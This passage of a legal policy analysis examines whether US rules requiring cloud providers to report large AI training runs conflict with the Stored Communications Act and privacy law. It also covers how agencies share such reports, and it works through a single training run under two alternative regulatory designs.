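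The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the President regulate certain foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. The government's best argument is that IEEPA also lets the President require any person to report on those transactions. Salgado and Litt replied that a general law doesn't override a later, more specific one, and that Congress could have exempted declared emergencies from the Stored Communications Act but didn't. They added that neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute.

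The Defense Production Act has the same weakness as a basis for reports by cloud providers. It is even older and does not mention customers' data. It also lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which suggests that Congress saw regulations and subpoenas as different. The Stored Communications Act lets the government use an administrative subpoena but does not mention regulations.

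A federal appeals court has rejected a similar reporting duty. Puerto Rico passed a law requiring phone companies to give the government the names, addresses and numbers of prepaid phone users, for a registry meant to help fight crime. In *Telecommunications Regulatory Board of Puerto Rico v. CTIA* (2014), the First Circuit held that the Stored Communications Act overrode that law. The registry covered far less information than Commerce's report. The government could have obtained every item in it with a subpoena, but the law required companies to hand over every user's details without one.

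That case concerned a local law, which gives way to a conflicting federal statute. Commerce's rule would have been federal, so a challenger would instead ask a court to set it aside as contrary to law. The case is still closely comparable, because the court had to decide whether a standing duty to report customers' identities was compatible with the act.

### What Commerce and the commenters said

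The conflict came up late because the report on AI training didn't exist when Commerce first asked for comments in 2021. Its plans then covered customer identification and restrictions on foreign hackers' accounts. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarized the 21 comments the department had received. On privacy, Commerce had asked mainly about European and Californian law, and it replied in general terms that the information either wasn't protected or fell within an exemption. Neither answer works for the report on training runs, since the Stored Communications Act protects the records and has no suitable exemption.

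After Commerce published the full proposal, several groups raised the objection. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition, wrote that the report "directly conflicts" with the act. SIIA (2024), a software trade group, counted the conflict among the proposal's "legal infirmities", and another trade group, BSA, asked Commerce to revise the duty. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) suggested splitting the AI report from the rest of the rule, and said that cloud providers didn't readily have access to some of the information the report required. Companies that would have had to pay for compliance had an obvious interest in objecting, but CDT, which had no such interest, reached the same conclusion.

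Salgado and Litt accepted that Commerce might have an explanation, but they found no acknowledgment of the problem in the proposal or the material published with it. Commerce never issued a final rule, so it never had to give an explanation.

CDT asked Commerce to drop the report or limit it to providers outside the act. It didn't think the record-keeping duty was illegal, because keeping records doesn't disclose them to the government. But it worried that providers would probably ask for passports and green cards, and keep copies to show auditors, because a driver's license doesn't prove that someone is a US citizen or permanent resident.

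### The Airbnb cases and consent

Consent is the most promising exception for a government that wants reports from cloud providers without a new statute. New York and New Orleans both relied on it when they demanded monthly data from Airbnb, and both did better on consent than on the Fourth Amendment.

New York's ordinance required booking companies to get their hosts' consent to the reports. A company could do this by announcing that anyone who kept using its website consented. Airbnb's complaint (reproduced in Docket Alarm, 2018) called this blanket, advance "consent" that let the city evade the usual legal process. The companies also argued that hosts would have no real choice.

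In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of NY* (2019), Judge Engelmayer called the claim under the Stored Communications Act "colorable" (plausible) but was not ready to find that it would probably succeed. Airbnb and HomeAway already required hosts to accept privacy policies that allowed disclosures to the authorities, and Engelmayer assumed the companies weren't arguing that these terms were coercive. He distinguished the Puerto Rico case because that law, unlike New York's, had no consent requirement.

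The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2025) went further and dismissed Airbnb's claim against New Orleans. Airbnb had argued that the city needed a warrant or court order for the dates, rents and number of bookings, and that even the city's subpoenas asked for more than the act allowed. Judge Zainey answered that all users had consented to disclosures required by law when they accepted a privacy policy. He didn't discuss whether that policy was specific enough. On appeal, Graves affirmed the dismissal of this claim and several others in a footnote that didn't name this claim or explain why it failed. The result binds Airbnb but gives other courts very little reasoning to follow.

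In an earlier dispute over rental data, a California appeals court enforced San Francisco's administrative subpoena to HomeAway and rejected the company's objection under the Stored Communications Act, according to Justia. Because the city used a subpoena, the case offers little guidance on reports required by a general rule.

These rulings help Commerce, but the reasoning in the two Airbnb cases is circular. The policy that Engelmayer quoted allowed disclosure only "if and to the extent" that the law required or permitted it, and the act permits the disclosure only if the customer has consented. A court therefore can't find consent in the policy without first deciding that the disclosure is lawful, which itself depends on consent. If an ordinary privacy policy is enough, almost every internet company already has its customers' consent to almost any report, and the act's ban on disclosure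 has little effect.

Section 2703 requires the customer's consent "to such disclosure", which seems to mean agreement to a particular release of information. A cloud contract could obtain that consent by stating that the provider will tell Commerce the customer's name and total usage if the customer passes 10^26 operations. A large developer with its own lawyers couldn't easily claim to have misunderstood that term.

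A developer could claim that it had no choice but to consent if a rule made every cloud provider insist on the clause. Engelmayer found no evidence of coercion in New York, but a rental host can advertise elsewhere, while a developer has few places to find tens of thousands of chips. Commerce's draft rule did not rely on consent, and CDT thought the consent exception didn't apply to it. A revised rule based on specific consent would have a reasonable chance in court, though probably a smaller one than the two Airbnb rulings suggest.

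Commerce could avoid the issue by having the developer file the report and the provider check that it had. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) proposed something similar for an international agreement, in which developers would report to their own governments and cloud companies would confirm that they had. In a domestic version, a provider would ask any customer approaching the threshold for a receipt from Commerce, and refuse to rent it more computing without one. The provider would disclose nothing to the government, so the ban wouldn't apply.

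### Bank customers have a different statute

Congress treated bank records differently. After the Supreme Court held in *Miller* that the Constitution did not give bank customers a chance to object, Congress gave some of them that chance by statute in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. When a federal agency subpoenas a customer's records from a bank, it generally has to send the customer a copy of the subpoena and explain why it wants the records. The customer then has 10 days, or 14 if the notice came by mail, to ask a court to block the subpoena.

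The act has large gaps. It protects individuals and partnerships of up to five people, but not corporations. It also exempts grand jury subpoenas from the notice requirement, so it wouldn't have entitled Mitch Miller to notice of the subpoenas in his case.

More importantly for compute reports, the act doesn't let a bank withhold information that it must report under a federal statute or "rule promulgated thereunder" (section 3413(d)). Congress needed this exception because banks were already reporting cash transactions above $10,000. A Treasury regulation can therefore require a bank to report on a customer without notice, a subpoena or the customer's consent.

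The Stored Communications Act, passed eight years later, has no equivalent of section 3413(d), so cloud customers have much better protection against routine reports than bank customers do. But the Act doesn't require the government to notify customers when it obtains their account records, which gives them less chance than bank customers to contest a subpoena.

That difference limits how far Commerce can rely on *California Bankers*, the 1974 bank case. The case is good authority that the Constitution lets the government require a company to file a short report about its customer, but not that a federal statute permits the same report from a cloud provider.

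### What Congress could change

A new act of Congress would solve the statutory problem. Congress can make an exception to its own earlier law, and courts would give effect to it as long as it was clear. Courts don't readily assume that one statute has silently repealed part of another, so the new law should name the sections it overrides. For example:

> Notwithstanding sections 2702 and 2703 of title 18, a compute provider shall report to the Secretary of Commerce the name, address and total usage of any customer whose usage exceeds 10^26 operations within 12 months.

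An exception to the Stored Communications Act has to mention both section 2702 and section 2703, because section 2702 restricts the provider and section 2703 restricts the government. If it mentioned only one, a lawyer could argue that the other still applied.

Congress could instead copy section 3413(d) and exempt every report that a federal rule requires. That would give agencies more flexibility, but it would also let any agency with a general power to demand information order cloud companies to report on their customers, including on subjects unrelated to AI. A list of permitted facts would solve Commerce's problem without giving agencies that power.

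The proposed Cloud Security Act would also need an exception, because the ban covers the voluntary reports it would invite from providers. State legislatures can't create such an exception. California can make developers report on themselves, as SB 53 does, but if it made cloud companies report on their customers, it would face the same objection Puerto Rico did.

A statute wouldn't remove the constitutional limits. Congress can authorize a report of names and totals because the Fourth Amendment gives customers little protection for that information, but it couldn't likewise let officials read customers' stored code without a warrant.

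### National-security access

The FBI can also get some provider records under section 2709 of the Stored Communications Act by issuing a national security letter, a written demand that needs no judge's approval. A senior official must certify that the information is relevant to an investigation to protect against international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities. The FBI can often forbid the company to tell the customer, though the company can ask a court to review the demand and the gag order.

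CDT told Commerce that the FBI could use national security letters to get subscriber information from a remote computing service. That may be too simple, because section 2709 refers to providers of communication services and doesn't mention remote computing services. Most large cloud companies also run email or messaging, so they would struggle to argue that the section doesn't cover them at all. A company that only rents out chips could make that argument more easily.

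Even where the power applies, it doesn't fit a compute rule well. The section lists a customer's name, address, length of service and telephone billing records, but not accelerator-hours, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2008 that the FBI can't demand anything outside that list. Since 2015 each letter has had to identify a specific person, entity, telephone number or account, so the FBI can't demand records on everyone who rented more than 10,000 chips. The power has no expiration date, but it belongs to the FBI, not Commerce.

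Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives the government much more access to what customers store. It lets the government compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States to obtain foreign intelligence. A special court approves the general procedures each year but doesn't approve individual targets. Officials can't target Americans or anyone in the United States. A foreign AI laboratory that rents US servers from abroad could be a target if the government expected to obtain foreign intelligence from it.

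Remote computing services are among the companies that must help under section 702. A related U.S. Code definition, which applies to lawsuits over assistance to intelligence agencies, also includes them. In April 2024 Congress widened the section 702 definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It excluded homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. The change followed a court ruling that one company didn't meet the old definition. The New York Times reported that the company ran a data center.

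Section 702's wider definition matters for the private clusters that may fall outside the Stored Communications Act. An operator that serves a single developer might not be offering computing "to the public", but it has access to equipment that stores communications. The Act's ban on routine disclosure might therefore not protect the developer, while section 702 could still allow collection if the developer was a foreign target abroad.

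The 2024 law extended section 702 only to April 20, 2026. If it expires, collection can continue under orders already in effect until they run out, but after that the government needs Congress to renew the program. Anyone relying on section 702 in December 2026 has to check the terms of the latest renewal, including whether it kept the 2024 definition.

Neither power could replace a reporting rule, because both depend on a particular investigation or intelligence target. Commerce would still have no regular way to learn about an American company's training run unless the company reported it.

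## Controlling what agencies do with reports they hold

The rules on warrants, subpoenas and court orders limit how officials get information from a company. They do much less to protect a threshold report once Commerce has received it, because they generally don't apply when an official opens a file that the government already holds lawfully, or sends it to another agency.

In *Jabara v. Webster* (1982), the Sixth Circuit held that a Michigan lawyer couldn't reasonably expect the National Security Agency to keep his intercepted overseas telegrams from the FBI until someone obtained a warrant. The agency had given the FBI summaries of the telegrams, and the court assumed that the agency had acquired them lawfully.

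Some judges have since treated searching stored data as a separate event from collecting it. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit held that searching emails already collected under section 702 could need its own justification under the Fourth Amendment. A trial judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI needed a warrant for some of those searches. But the case involved the content of private messages, and a court is unlikely to extend it to a report of a company's name and the size of its training run, so the company has to rely mainly on statutes. The Freedom of Information Act usually lets agencies keep confidential business information from the public and from competitors, so the larger risk is reuse inside the government.

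### Searching the bank reports

The bank reports whose filing requirement the Supreme Court upheld in 1974 now go into a database run by the Treasury's FinCEN bureau. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million currency reports that fiscal year, along with 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, which describe transactions that may involve a crime. Directly searching the database was open to 464 federal, state and local agencies. Officials ran more than 63.9 million searches, or about 175,000 a day.

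No judge approves these searches. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) describes how an agency gets access. The agency first writes to FinCEN explaining why it needs the data. If FinCEN agrees, the two sign a memorandum of understanding, and a coordinator at the agency decides which employees get accounts. Those employees can then search the database for official business.

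Officials open only a small share of the reports they search. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 167 million currency reports filed over ten years. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 percent of them. Yet an estimated 47 percent of those agencies searched the reports as standard practice in every investigation. Typically, an investigator enters a suspect's name, the system compares it with everyone's reports, and the investigator opens only the matches.

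The 5.4 percent figure is only a rough measure of how much investigators use the reports. GAO noted that they can read parts of a report in the search results without opening it, and can download up to 5,000 reports at once without reading any.

Bank customers get some practical privacy because their records are held among millions of others, but AI developers wouldn't have that protection. Commerce expected at most 15 companies to file reports under its 2024 proposal, so a curious official with access could read all of them in an afternoon.

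The bank database is also hard to supervise because agencies have copied much of it. About 96 percent of the searches in 2025 came from federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems. In March 2023, nine agencies had agreements to download it. GAO found that these agencies must keep access logs, but that FinCEN doesn't track how they use the downloaded data.

The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that about 35,000 people had access through these bulk copies in 2019, compared with 14,000 through the portal. FinCEN had no record of why it began handing out bulk copies, hadn't documented its reviews of agencies' requests, and hadn't checked later whether the agencies still needed the data. FedScoop reported in *Treasury watchdog finds poor data practices in financial crimes unit* that one bank regulator received bulk data without a written agreement for more than a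 decade, until FinCEN ended its access in 2022.

FinCEN accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. It said it had updated more than 70 percent of its agreements and would reassess bulk access every five years. Those changes should help, but the audit shows the risk of relying on agreements between agencies to protect compute reports. FinCEN had procedures in writing for years but often didn't follow them, and the people named in the reports had no practical way of finding out.

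### Prescription records in New York and New Hampshire

Safeguards can help a reporting rule survive a constitutional challenge. In 1972 New York passed a law requiring doctors or pharmacists to send the state a copy of every prescription for the most dangerous legal drugs, with the patient's name, address and age. The state received about 100,000 forms a month and entered them into a computer. Patients and doctors sued, arguing that people would avoid treatment for fear that the state's records would label them drug addicts.

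The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977). Justice John Paul Stevens described the state's precautions. The state kept the forms in a vault, destroyed them after five years, and ran the computer with no outside connection. Seventeen employees had access to the files, and 24 investigators could look into suspected overprescribing. Anyone who willfully revealed a patient's identity could go to prison for a year. In the first 20 months, officials used the computerized data in only two investigations of patients.

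Stevens dismissed the Fourth Amendment claim in a footnote. He gave more attention to a broader constitutional interest in keeping personal matters private, and found that the New York program didn't threaten it enough to violate the Constitution. He did not decide how the Constitution would apply if officials disclosed the data without justification, or if a system lacked "comparable security provisions". Justice Brennan agreed with the result but warned that computers "vastly increase the potential for abuse". He thought officials would need a compelling reason to share such records widely. Justice Stewart replied that the Constitution contains no general right to privacy.

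The Supreme Court hasn't settled that disagreement. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), it assumed that a right to keep personal information private might exist, then upheld background checks on contract employees partly because the Privacy Act restricted disclosure of the answers. Commerce could use both cases to defend a compute reporting requirement with good safeguards. They would be much less useful to a developer whose report had reached another agency, because the size of a company's training run is hardly personal information.

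New Hampshire gave its own prescription database stronger protection. Under state law, the police needed a court order based on probable cause to get a patient's records and could not search the database themselves. The state deleted each record after three years. In June 2018 the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sent an administrative subpoena to the program's manager, Michelle Ricco Jonas, for one person's records since February 2016. The state told the DEA to get a court order.

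The DEA won *United States Department of Justice v. Michelle Ricco Jonas* (2022) in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. Chief Judge Jeffrey Howard first held that the agency could use its subpoena power, because Congress had authorized it to demand "any records" relevant to a drug investigation, from any state. A subpoena to the person who keeps the records wasn't a lawsuit against New Hampshire, and the statute covered state agencies anyway.

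Howard then rejected the Fourth Amendment argument for two reasons. First, pharmacies are a closely regulated industry, and federal agents could already inspect a pharmacy's own records without a warrant. Those records contained essentially the same information, so patients didn't gain a new expectation of privacy when the state put it in one place. Second, he applied the third-party doctrine. A prescription might reveal a diagnosis, but he thought prescription records were closer to the limited information in Mitch Miller's checks than to the record of Timothy Carpenter's movements.

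The second reason looks weaker since *Chatrie*. A sick person can't easily avoid filling a prescription, and Justice Kagan's examples of what location data can reveal included a visit to a psychiatrist. The first reason doesn't fit cloud computing well, because the industry isn't closely regulated. But neither point would help an AI developer much, since the number of chips it rented doesn't reveal anyone's illness.

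New Hampshire's own requirement of a court order didn't stop the DEA, because the trial court held that federal drug law overrode it. The state didn't contest that ruling on appeal. Likewise, if a federal agency had authority to subpoena the safety reports that developers file under California's SB 53, a state promise of confidentiality might not protect them.

Only the deletion rule in New Hampshire's law could have defeated the subpoena. If the DEA had asked for prescriptions from early 2015, the state would already have deleted the records.

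### Four federal confidentiality statutes

A federal agency doesn't usually need a subpoena to get another agency's files, because it can ask for them. Whether Commerce could agree to share the report would depend on the legal authority it had used to collect it. The table covers the four statutes most likely to matter.

| Statute | Information it covers | Sharing with other agencies | Can the subject of a report enforce it? |
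|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Information collected under section 705, if the President deems it confidential or the supplier asks for confidentiality | Unclear, and the President can permit disclosure for national defense | No express right to sue, but perhaps through general administrative law |
| Export Control Reform Act, section 1761(h) | Information from export licensing, reporting, record-keeping and enforcement | Allowed, and sometimes required for enforcement | Probably not |
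| Trade Secrets Act | Confidential business information held by federal employees | Allowed if "authorized by law" | Not directly, but a company can challenge a planned disclosure |
| Privacy Act | Records on US citizens and permanent residents that an agency retrieves by name or other identifier | Allowed for announced "routine uses" and for written law-enforcement requests | Yes, if the subject is a covered individual |

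The **Defense Production Act** would have covered the quarterly reports in Commerce's 2024 proposal. It bars officials from publishing or disclosing the information, but no court seems to have decided whether a transfer to the FBI is a disclosure. The government could argue that Congress was concerned about disclosure outside the government. A developer could answer that the Act's confidentiality section has no exception for other agencies, whereas the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 specifically protects information from "public disclosure".

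The company that supplies the information can ask for confidentiality. If a cloud provider had to report on a customer under this act, the provider would be the supplier, so the customer would have to rely on the provider to ask.

**Export Control Reform Act.** Commerce's export control powers would give a developer less protection. Agencies that enforce export controls must share relevant information with one another, and a developer can't use the usual kind of lawsuit against an agency to challenge most of what agencies do under the act. The act would cover information that a data center operator submits for a license under the November 2026 rule. IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute behind the cloud proposal, has no general section that keeps the reports it authorizes confidential.

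Under the **Trade Secrets Act**, a federal employee who reveals a company's confidential business information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. Only the government can prosecute. But in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court let the carmaker seek court review of an agency's plan to release reports it had filed as a federal contractor. Chrysler could do so under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging agency decisions.

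A developer could try the same if it learned in time that Commerce planned to send its report to another agency, but nobody would have to tell the developer. Commerce could also argue that the transfer was authorized by law, since the Paperwork Reduction Act lets agencies share information they collect if no other law forbids it. After a transfer, the penalties for unlawful disclosure also apply to the receiving agency's employees. That discourages them from leaking the report, but not from using it to investigate the developer.

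The Privacy Act of 1974 gives AI companies no rights. It might protect company owners whose birth dates and passport numbers appear in a customer file, but only if they are US citizens or permanent residents and the agency looks up the record by their names or ID numbers. If Commerce filed the records under the company's name, the owners could lose that protection.

The exception for routine uses is also broad. A routine use has to be compatible with the agency's purpose in collecting the record, but the agency writes its own list of routine uses and publishes it in a notice. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General, FinCEN was giving other agencies bulk copies and did not mention this in its notice.

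Individuals can sue an agency for breaking the Privacy Act, but they may not recover damages. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Social Security Administration had shared a pilot's records with transportation officials, who learned that he had HIV. The trial court found that the agencies had broken the act, but the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't recover damages for emotional distress because the act covers only proven financial loss. A developer's owners would have the same difficulty if an agency shared their records and this embarrassed them but caused no financial loss.

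### Tax and health data for immigration enforcement

Several of these limits depend on choices that officials can reverse. On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, which told agencies to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records to look for waste, fraud and abuse. It directed agencies to share and combine these records "to the maximum extent consistent with law". It gave them 30 days to rescind or change guidance that hindered sharing, and required them to review their regulations and Privacy Act notices.

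The order couldn't repeal a statute, but an agreement between agencies, an internal policy or a list of routine uses would be much easier to change. If Commerce promised developers in a guidance document not to share their reports, a later administration could drop the promise within weeks.

Immigration authorities' requests for other agencies' data have tested both kinds of protection. Tax records have unusually strong protection because Congress tightened the law after Watergate. The IRS can give another agency a taxpayer's address for a criminal investigation unrelated to taxes. But the agency must first supply the person's name and address, which limits it to people it has already identified, as CPA Practice Advisor explained in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*.

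In 2025 the IRS agreed to process requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. Raymond reported in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026) that the IRS's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even one that wasn't a real ZIP code. The IRS had shared 47,289 records before a trial judge blocked the policy in November 2025.

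The D.C. Circuit ruled on the arrangement twice in 2026. In February it refused to block the agreement because the tax code clearly lets the IRS disclose an address in response to a valid request, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. In September a different panel upheld the order against the IRS's handling of the requests. Judge Cornelia Pillard found that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records without checking that each request met the legal conditions. She called the administration's complaint that the ruling hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

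These rulings are consistent, because Congress had allowed the IRS to share addresses only if it met certain conditions. The court added that officials who willfully break the tax privacy law face "steep civil and criminal consequences", FedScoop reported. The courts upheld the conditions, but only after ICE had received tens of thousands of records.

The health data had weaker protection. In 2025 federal health officials gave immigration authorities information about people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. California and other states sued. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily barred immigration authorities from using those states' data, mainly because the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without adequately explaining why. In December, after the agencies had produced an explanation, he allowed them to share basic details such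 as addresses, which he found the law clearly permitted, but continued to block the rest.

A developer whose report was protected only by policy should expect something similar. A court might make Commerce explain why it changed the policy, but probably wouldn't hold Commerce to the old one forever. A statute with specific conditions gives much firmer protection, provided somebody learns about a violation and can sue.

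### Clauses that would bind

Congress would have to write the limits into the statute that creates the reporting duty, since Commerce could later amend its own regulation. The statute could say:

- The Secretary may use a report only to administer this act and to assess risks to national defense from large AI training runs. No other federal official may obtain or use it except as this section allows, notwithstanding any other law.
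- The Secretary must log every search and every viewing of a report, with the official's name, the date and the reason. Nobody may make a bulk copy for another agency.
- Another agency may obtain a report for law enforcement only if a federal judge finds specific facts showing that it is relevant to a criminal investigation of a named person or company.
- The Secretary must delete each report three years after receiving it, unless a court orders otherwise, and must make sure that every agency with a copy does the same.
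- A developer or customer identified in a report may sue to stop a violation and recover fixed damages. No agency may use information obtained in violation of this section as evidence against them.

**Purpose limits.** The phrase "national defense" is broad, and an official might stretch it to cover an unrelated dispute with a developer. A purpose limit would be easier to enforce if it named a few forbidden uses, such as tax collection, immigration enforcement and antitrust cases.

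A strict limit could block sharing that the government needs. Commerce might need nuclear weapons experts at the Energy Department to interpret a developer's test results, or have to warn the FBI that foreign spies were trying to steal a model. Congress could list the agencies that may help with a particular assessment and require them to follow the same rules. It could also let Commerce share a report immediately in an emergency, but require it to explain the decision to a judge within a few days.

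A query log is useful only if somebody outside the office reads it. With reports from 15 companies, Commerce's inspector general could easily check every entry, which would be impossible for the 63.9 million searches of bank data. The ban on bulk copies is just as important, because Commerce can't log searches of copies on another agency's computers.

**Court orders.** Under the tax code, federal prosecutors already generally need a judge's order to get a person's tax return for a criminal case that isn't about taxes. The Corporate Transparency Act likewise requires state and local police to get a court's authorization before seeing ownership reports. The standard in the third clause resembles the one officials probably have to meet to get usage totals from a cloud provider, so they couldn't avoid that standard by asking Commerce for the same figures.

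Investigators could still subpoena a developer directly. The developer would then know about the demand and could object, which it can't do when agencies share its report with each other. To give the developer the same chance to object, the judge should normally notify it before releasing the report, unless notice would endanger the investigation.

A regulation setting deletion dates might not be enough, because federal agencies generally can't destroy records without approval from the National Archives. According to GAO, FinCEN kept currency reports accessible indefinitely until it changed systems in June 2024. Keeping reports for three years would give Commerce time to compare a developer's successive training runs. It could keep statistics for longer if they didn't identify anyone.

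**The right to sue.** Congress should set minimum damages, because a developer would struggle to prove what it lost when an investigator read its report. The tax code sets the minimum at $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure. If all 47,289 disclosures of taxpayer records to ICE were unlawful and every taxpayer sued successfully, the total would be about $47 million. For a report on a frontier training run, $1,000 would be trivial to both sides, so the minimum would have to be much higher.

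The law also needs to make the ban on using the evidence explicit, because courts often admit evidence that officials obtained by breaking a statute unless Congress has barred it.

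## One training run taken through both designs

This illustrative example uses round numbers. A US company rents 25,000 accelerators (AI chips) from a cloud provider to train one model. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so together they perform 10^19 a second and reach the threshold of 10^26 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If the run starts on March 1, 2027, it crosses the threshold on June 24. The provider has 50,000 customers, and three of them cross the threshold that year.

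### Following the report

Suppose Congress requires providers to report any customer whose usage exceeds 10^26 operations within 12 months, and creates the exception to the Stored Communications Act that such a report needs. The report gives the customer's name, address and total usage, and the period covered. The provider has 15 days to file, so this report is due by July 9.

Commerce receives three reports from this provider in the year and learns nothing about its other 49,997 customers. The reports are short, but anyone who sees the total can work out, at $2 per accelerator-hour, that the company spent about $140 million on computing, which a competitor would like to know.

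The provider could object before filing if the rule offers the kind of review that *Patel* requires for inspections. It would probably lose, because the report is so similar to the one in *California Bankers*. The customer could sue months before the report is due, because it knows before signing the rental contract that a 116-day run will cross the threshold. But its Fourth Amendment claim would probably fail under *Miller*, and unless the rule requires notice, nobody has to tell the customer when the provider files.

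An FBI agent investigating the company on an unrelated matter could then ask Commerce for the report. If the statute doesn't restrict other agencies' use of the report, the agent may not need a judge's approval.

### Following the file

Suppose the government instead adopts a know-your-customer rule like the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal, but extends it to Americans. The provider keeps 50,000 customer files, each with identity and payment details and a log of every access. If each customer logs in once a day, 250 working days a year, the provider adds 12.5 million log entries a year. The proposal's two-year retention period would begin only when a customer left, so if a customer stayed ten years, the provider would have to keep the oldest entries for twelve.

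In a pure version of this design, the provider sends nothing until an official demands it. But Commerce's proposal would have required each provider to file an annual certification with details about foreign customers it couldn't identify. Those details could raise the same problem under the Stored Communications Act as a report on a training run.

Suppose that in 2028 a former employee tells a federal investigator that the company secretly trained its model for a laboratory on a US export blacklist. The investigator has to choose a form of legal process for each kind of record:

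- a subpoena for the company's name, address and payment details, and probably its login times
- probably a court order for its total usage and its owners' passport numbers
- a warrant for its code, training data and model weights.

The employee's account might supply the specific facts that a court order requires. The provider could contest any of these demands, but the company might not hear about the subpoena or the court order.

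Without a criminal investigation, an official who only wants to know which companies are training large models couldn't get the order for usage totals. If the official subpoenaed the provider for records on 100 randomly chosen customers, the chance of including even one of the three large ones would be less than 1 percent, and the official still wouldn't see how much computing any of them had used. The provider's files are therefore useful mainly when someone has already identified a suspect.

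The table compares the two designs on these facts.

| | Threshold report | Standing customer records |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 3 customers a year | 50,000 customers, and the owners of corporate customers |
| Fields exposed without suspicion | Name, address, total usage and dates | None, if officials must use legal process |
| Legal process | None beyond the statute that requires the report | Subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the record |
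| Notice to the customer | None unless the rule requires it, but the customer can predict the report | Usually none for account records |
| Who can object | The provider, before filing, if the rule allows it; the customer's claim is very weak | The provider, in court; the customer has a strong claim only to stored content |
| Later reuse | Other agencies can ask Commerce, unless a statute stops them | An agency needs legal process to get a file from the provider, but may then share its copy |

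### A threshold of 10^23

If the threshold were 10^23, the same cluster would cross it in 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. A customer who ran a single server with eight of these chips all year would also cross it, at a cost of about $140,000, which universities and many ordinary businesses can afford. If one customer in ten used that much computing, the provider would report 5,000 customers a year instead of three.

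A reporting requirement would probably be valid at a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it would be much harder to defend under *California Bankers* if the threshold were low enough to cover more than unusually large users.

Executive Order 14110 applied its threshold of 10^23 operations only to models trained mainly on biological data. Commerce's draft rule for developers, on GovInfo, left those models to a separate survey. A cloud provider couldn't easily apply the 10^23 threshold, because it would have to find out what its customers' training data contained. A rule about biological models should therefore put the duty on the developer.

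### Monthly reports on every customer

If the provider had to report every customer's usage each month, Commerce would receive 600,000 reports a year instead of three. The provider would then have a strong Fourth Amendment objection, based on *Patel* and the New York Airbnb ruling, but its customers' objection would still be weak under *Miller*.

Later reuse of the records would also become a bigger problem, because an investigator could look up any of the 50,000 customers in Commerce's records without going to the provider. Under the standing-record design, the investigator would at least need a subpoena.

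### Job logs

Commerce might ask for job logs to check whether a reported customer had trained a large model. The customer's Fourth Amendment claim would then go from very weak to uncertain, because after *Chatrie* a court might protect detailed logs. The Stored Communications Act would normally require a court order for the logs, and a warrant for any of the customer's own words in them. If a court held that the Fourth Amendment protected the logs, Congress couldn't remove that protection by adding them to the mandatory report.

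Asking for only one day of logs wouldn't avoid the constitutional problem. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that if requests covering a short period were exempt, officials could simply keep making new ones. It also repeated that a search is lawful or unlawful from the start, whatever it turns up. If job logs are protected, Commerce couldn't defend its demand by showing that these particular logs contained nothing sensitive.

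Software might be able to sort the customers instead. Heim and colleagues describe research in which classifiers used data from the chips to distinguish AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. At that rate, software that checked all 50,000 customers would misclassify about 2,500 of them to find at most three. Commerce could more simply ask those three customers how they had used the compute.

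### A foreign company

A foreign company that rents the chips from abroad would generally have no Fourth Amendment objection, even to a demand for its code. The Stored Communications Act would still protect the company, so officials would normally need a warrant for that code.

The report could also arrive much earlier. Under the Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal, the 15 days could begin when a foreign customer signed an agreement to train a large enough model. If the customer signed on February 1, the report would be due on February 16, almost two weeks before training began. A US company could also trigger a report by giving a foreign developer compute as part of an investment, if it had reason to believe the developer would use the compute for such a model.

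A provider that failed to report could face a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or about $280 million in this example. It would have 30 days to contest a proposed penalty, but that isn't an adequate substitute for precompliance review, because the Secretary of Commerce would decide the dispute, and only after accusing the provider of a violation.

Export controls might matter more than either design if the customer's parent company is in China. The November 2026 rule targets remote access through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). If the 25,000 chips had the same rating as Nvidia H100s, they would total about 33 times the rule's threshold for "significant" computing. Supplying chips to such a data center for this customer would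 require a license.

The US company in the original example could also appear in an export report if it trained its model in Malaysia. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Morrison Foerster notes that transactions for qualifying users headquartered in the US are exempt, but the exporter has to report them.

### An individual researcher

A mandatory report on a 10^26-operation training run would almost never name an individual researcher, but a cloud provider's standing customer records would cover her even if she rented one chip for an afternoon. Her login history would give her a stronger Fourth Amendment argument than a company would have.

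She could also appear in a report if the threshold fell to 10^23. Unlike a company, she might then be able to sue under the Privacy Act if an agency misused the report.

### The developer reports instead

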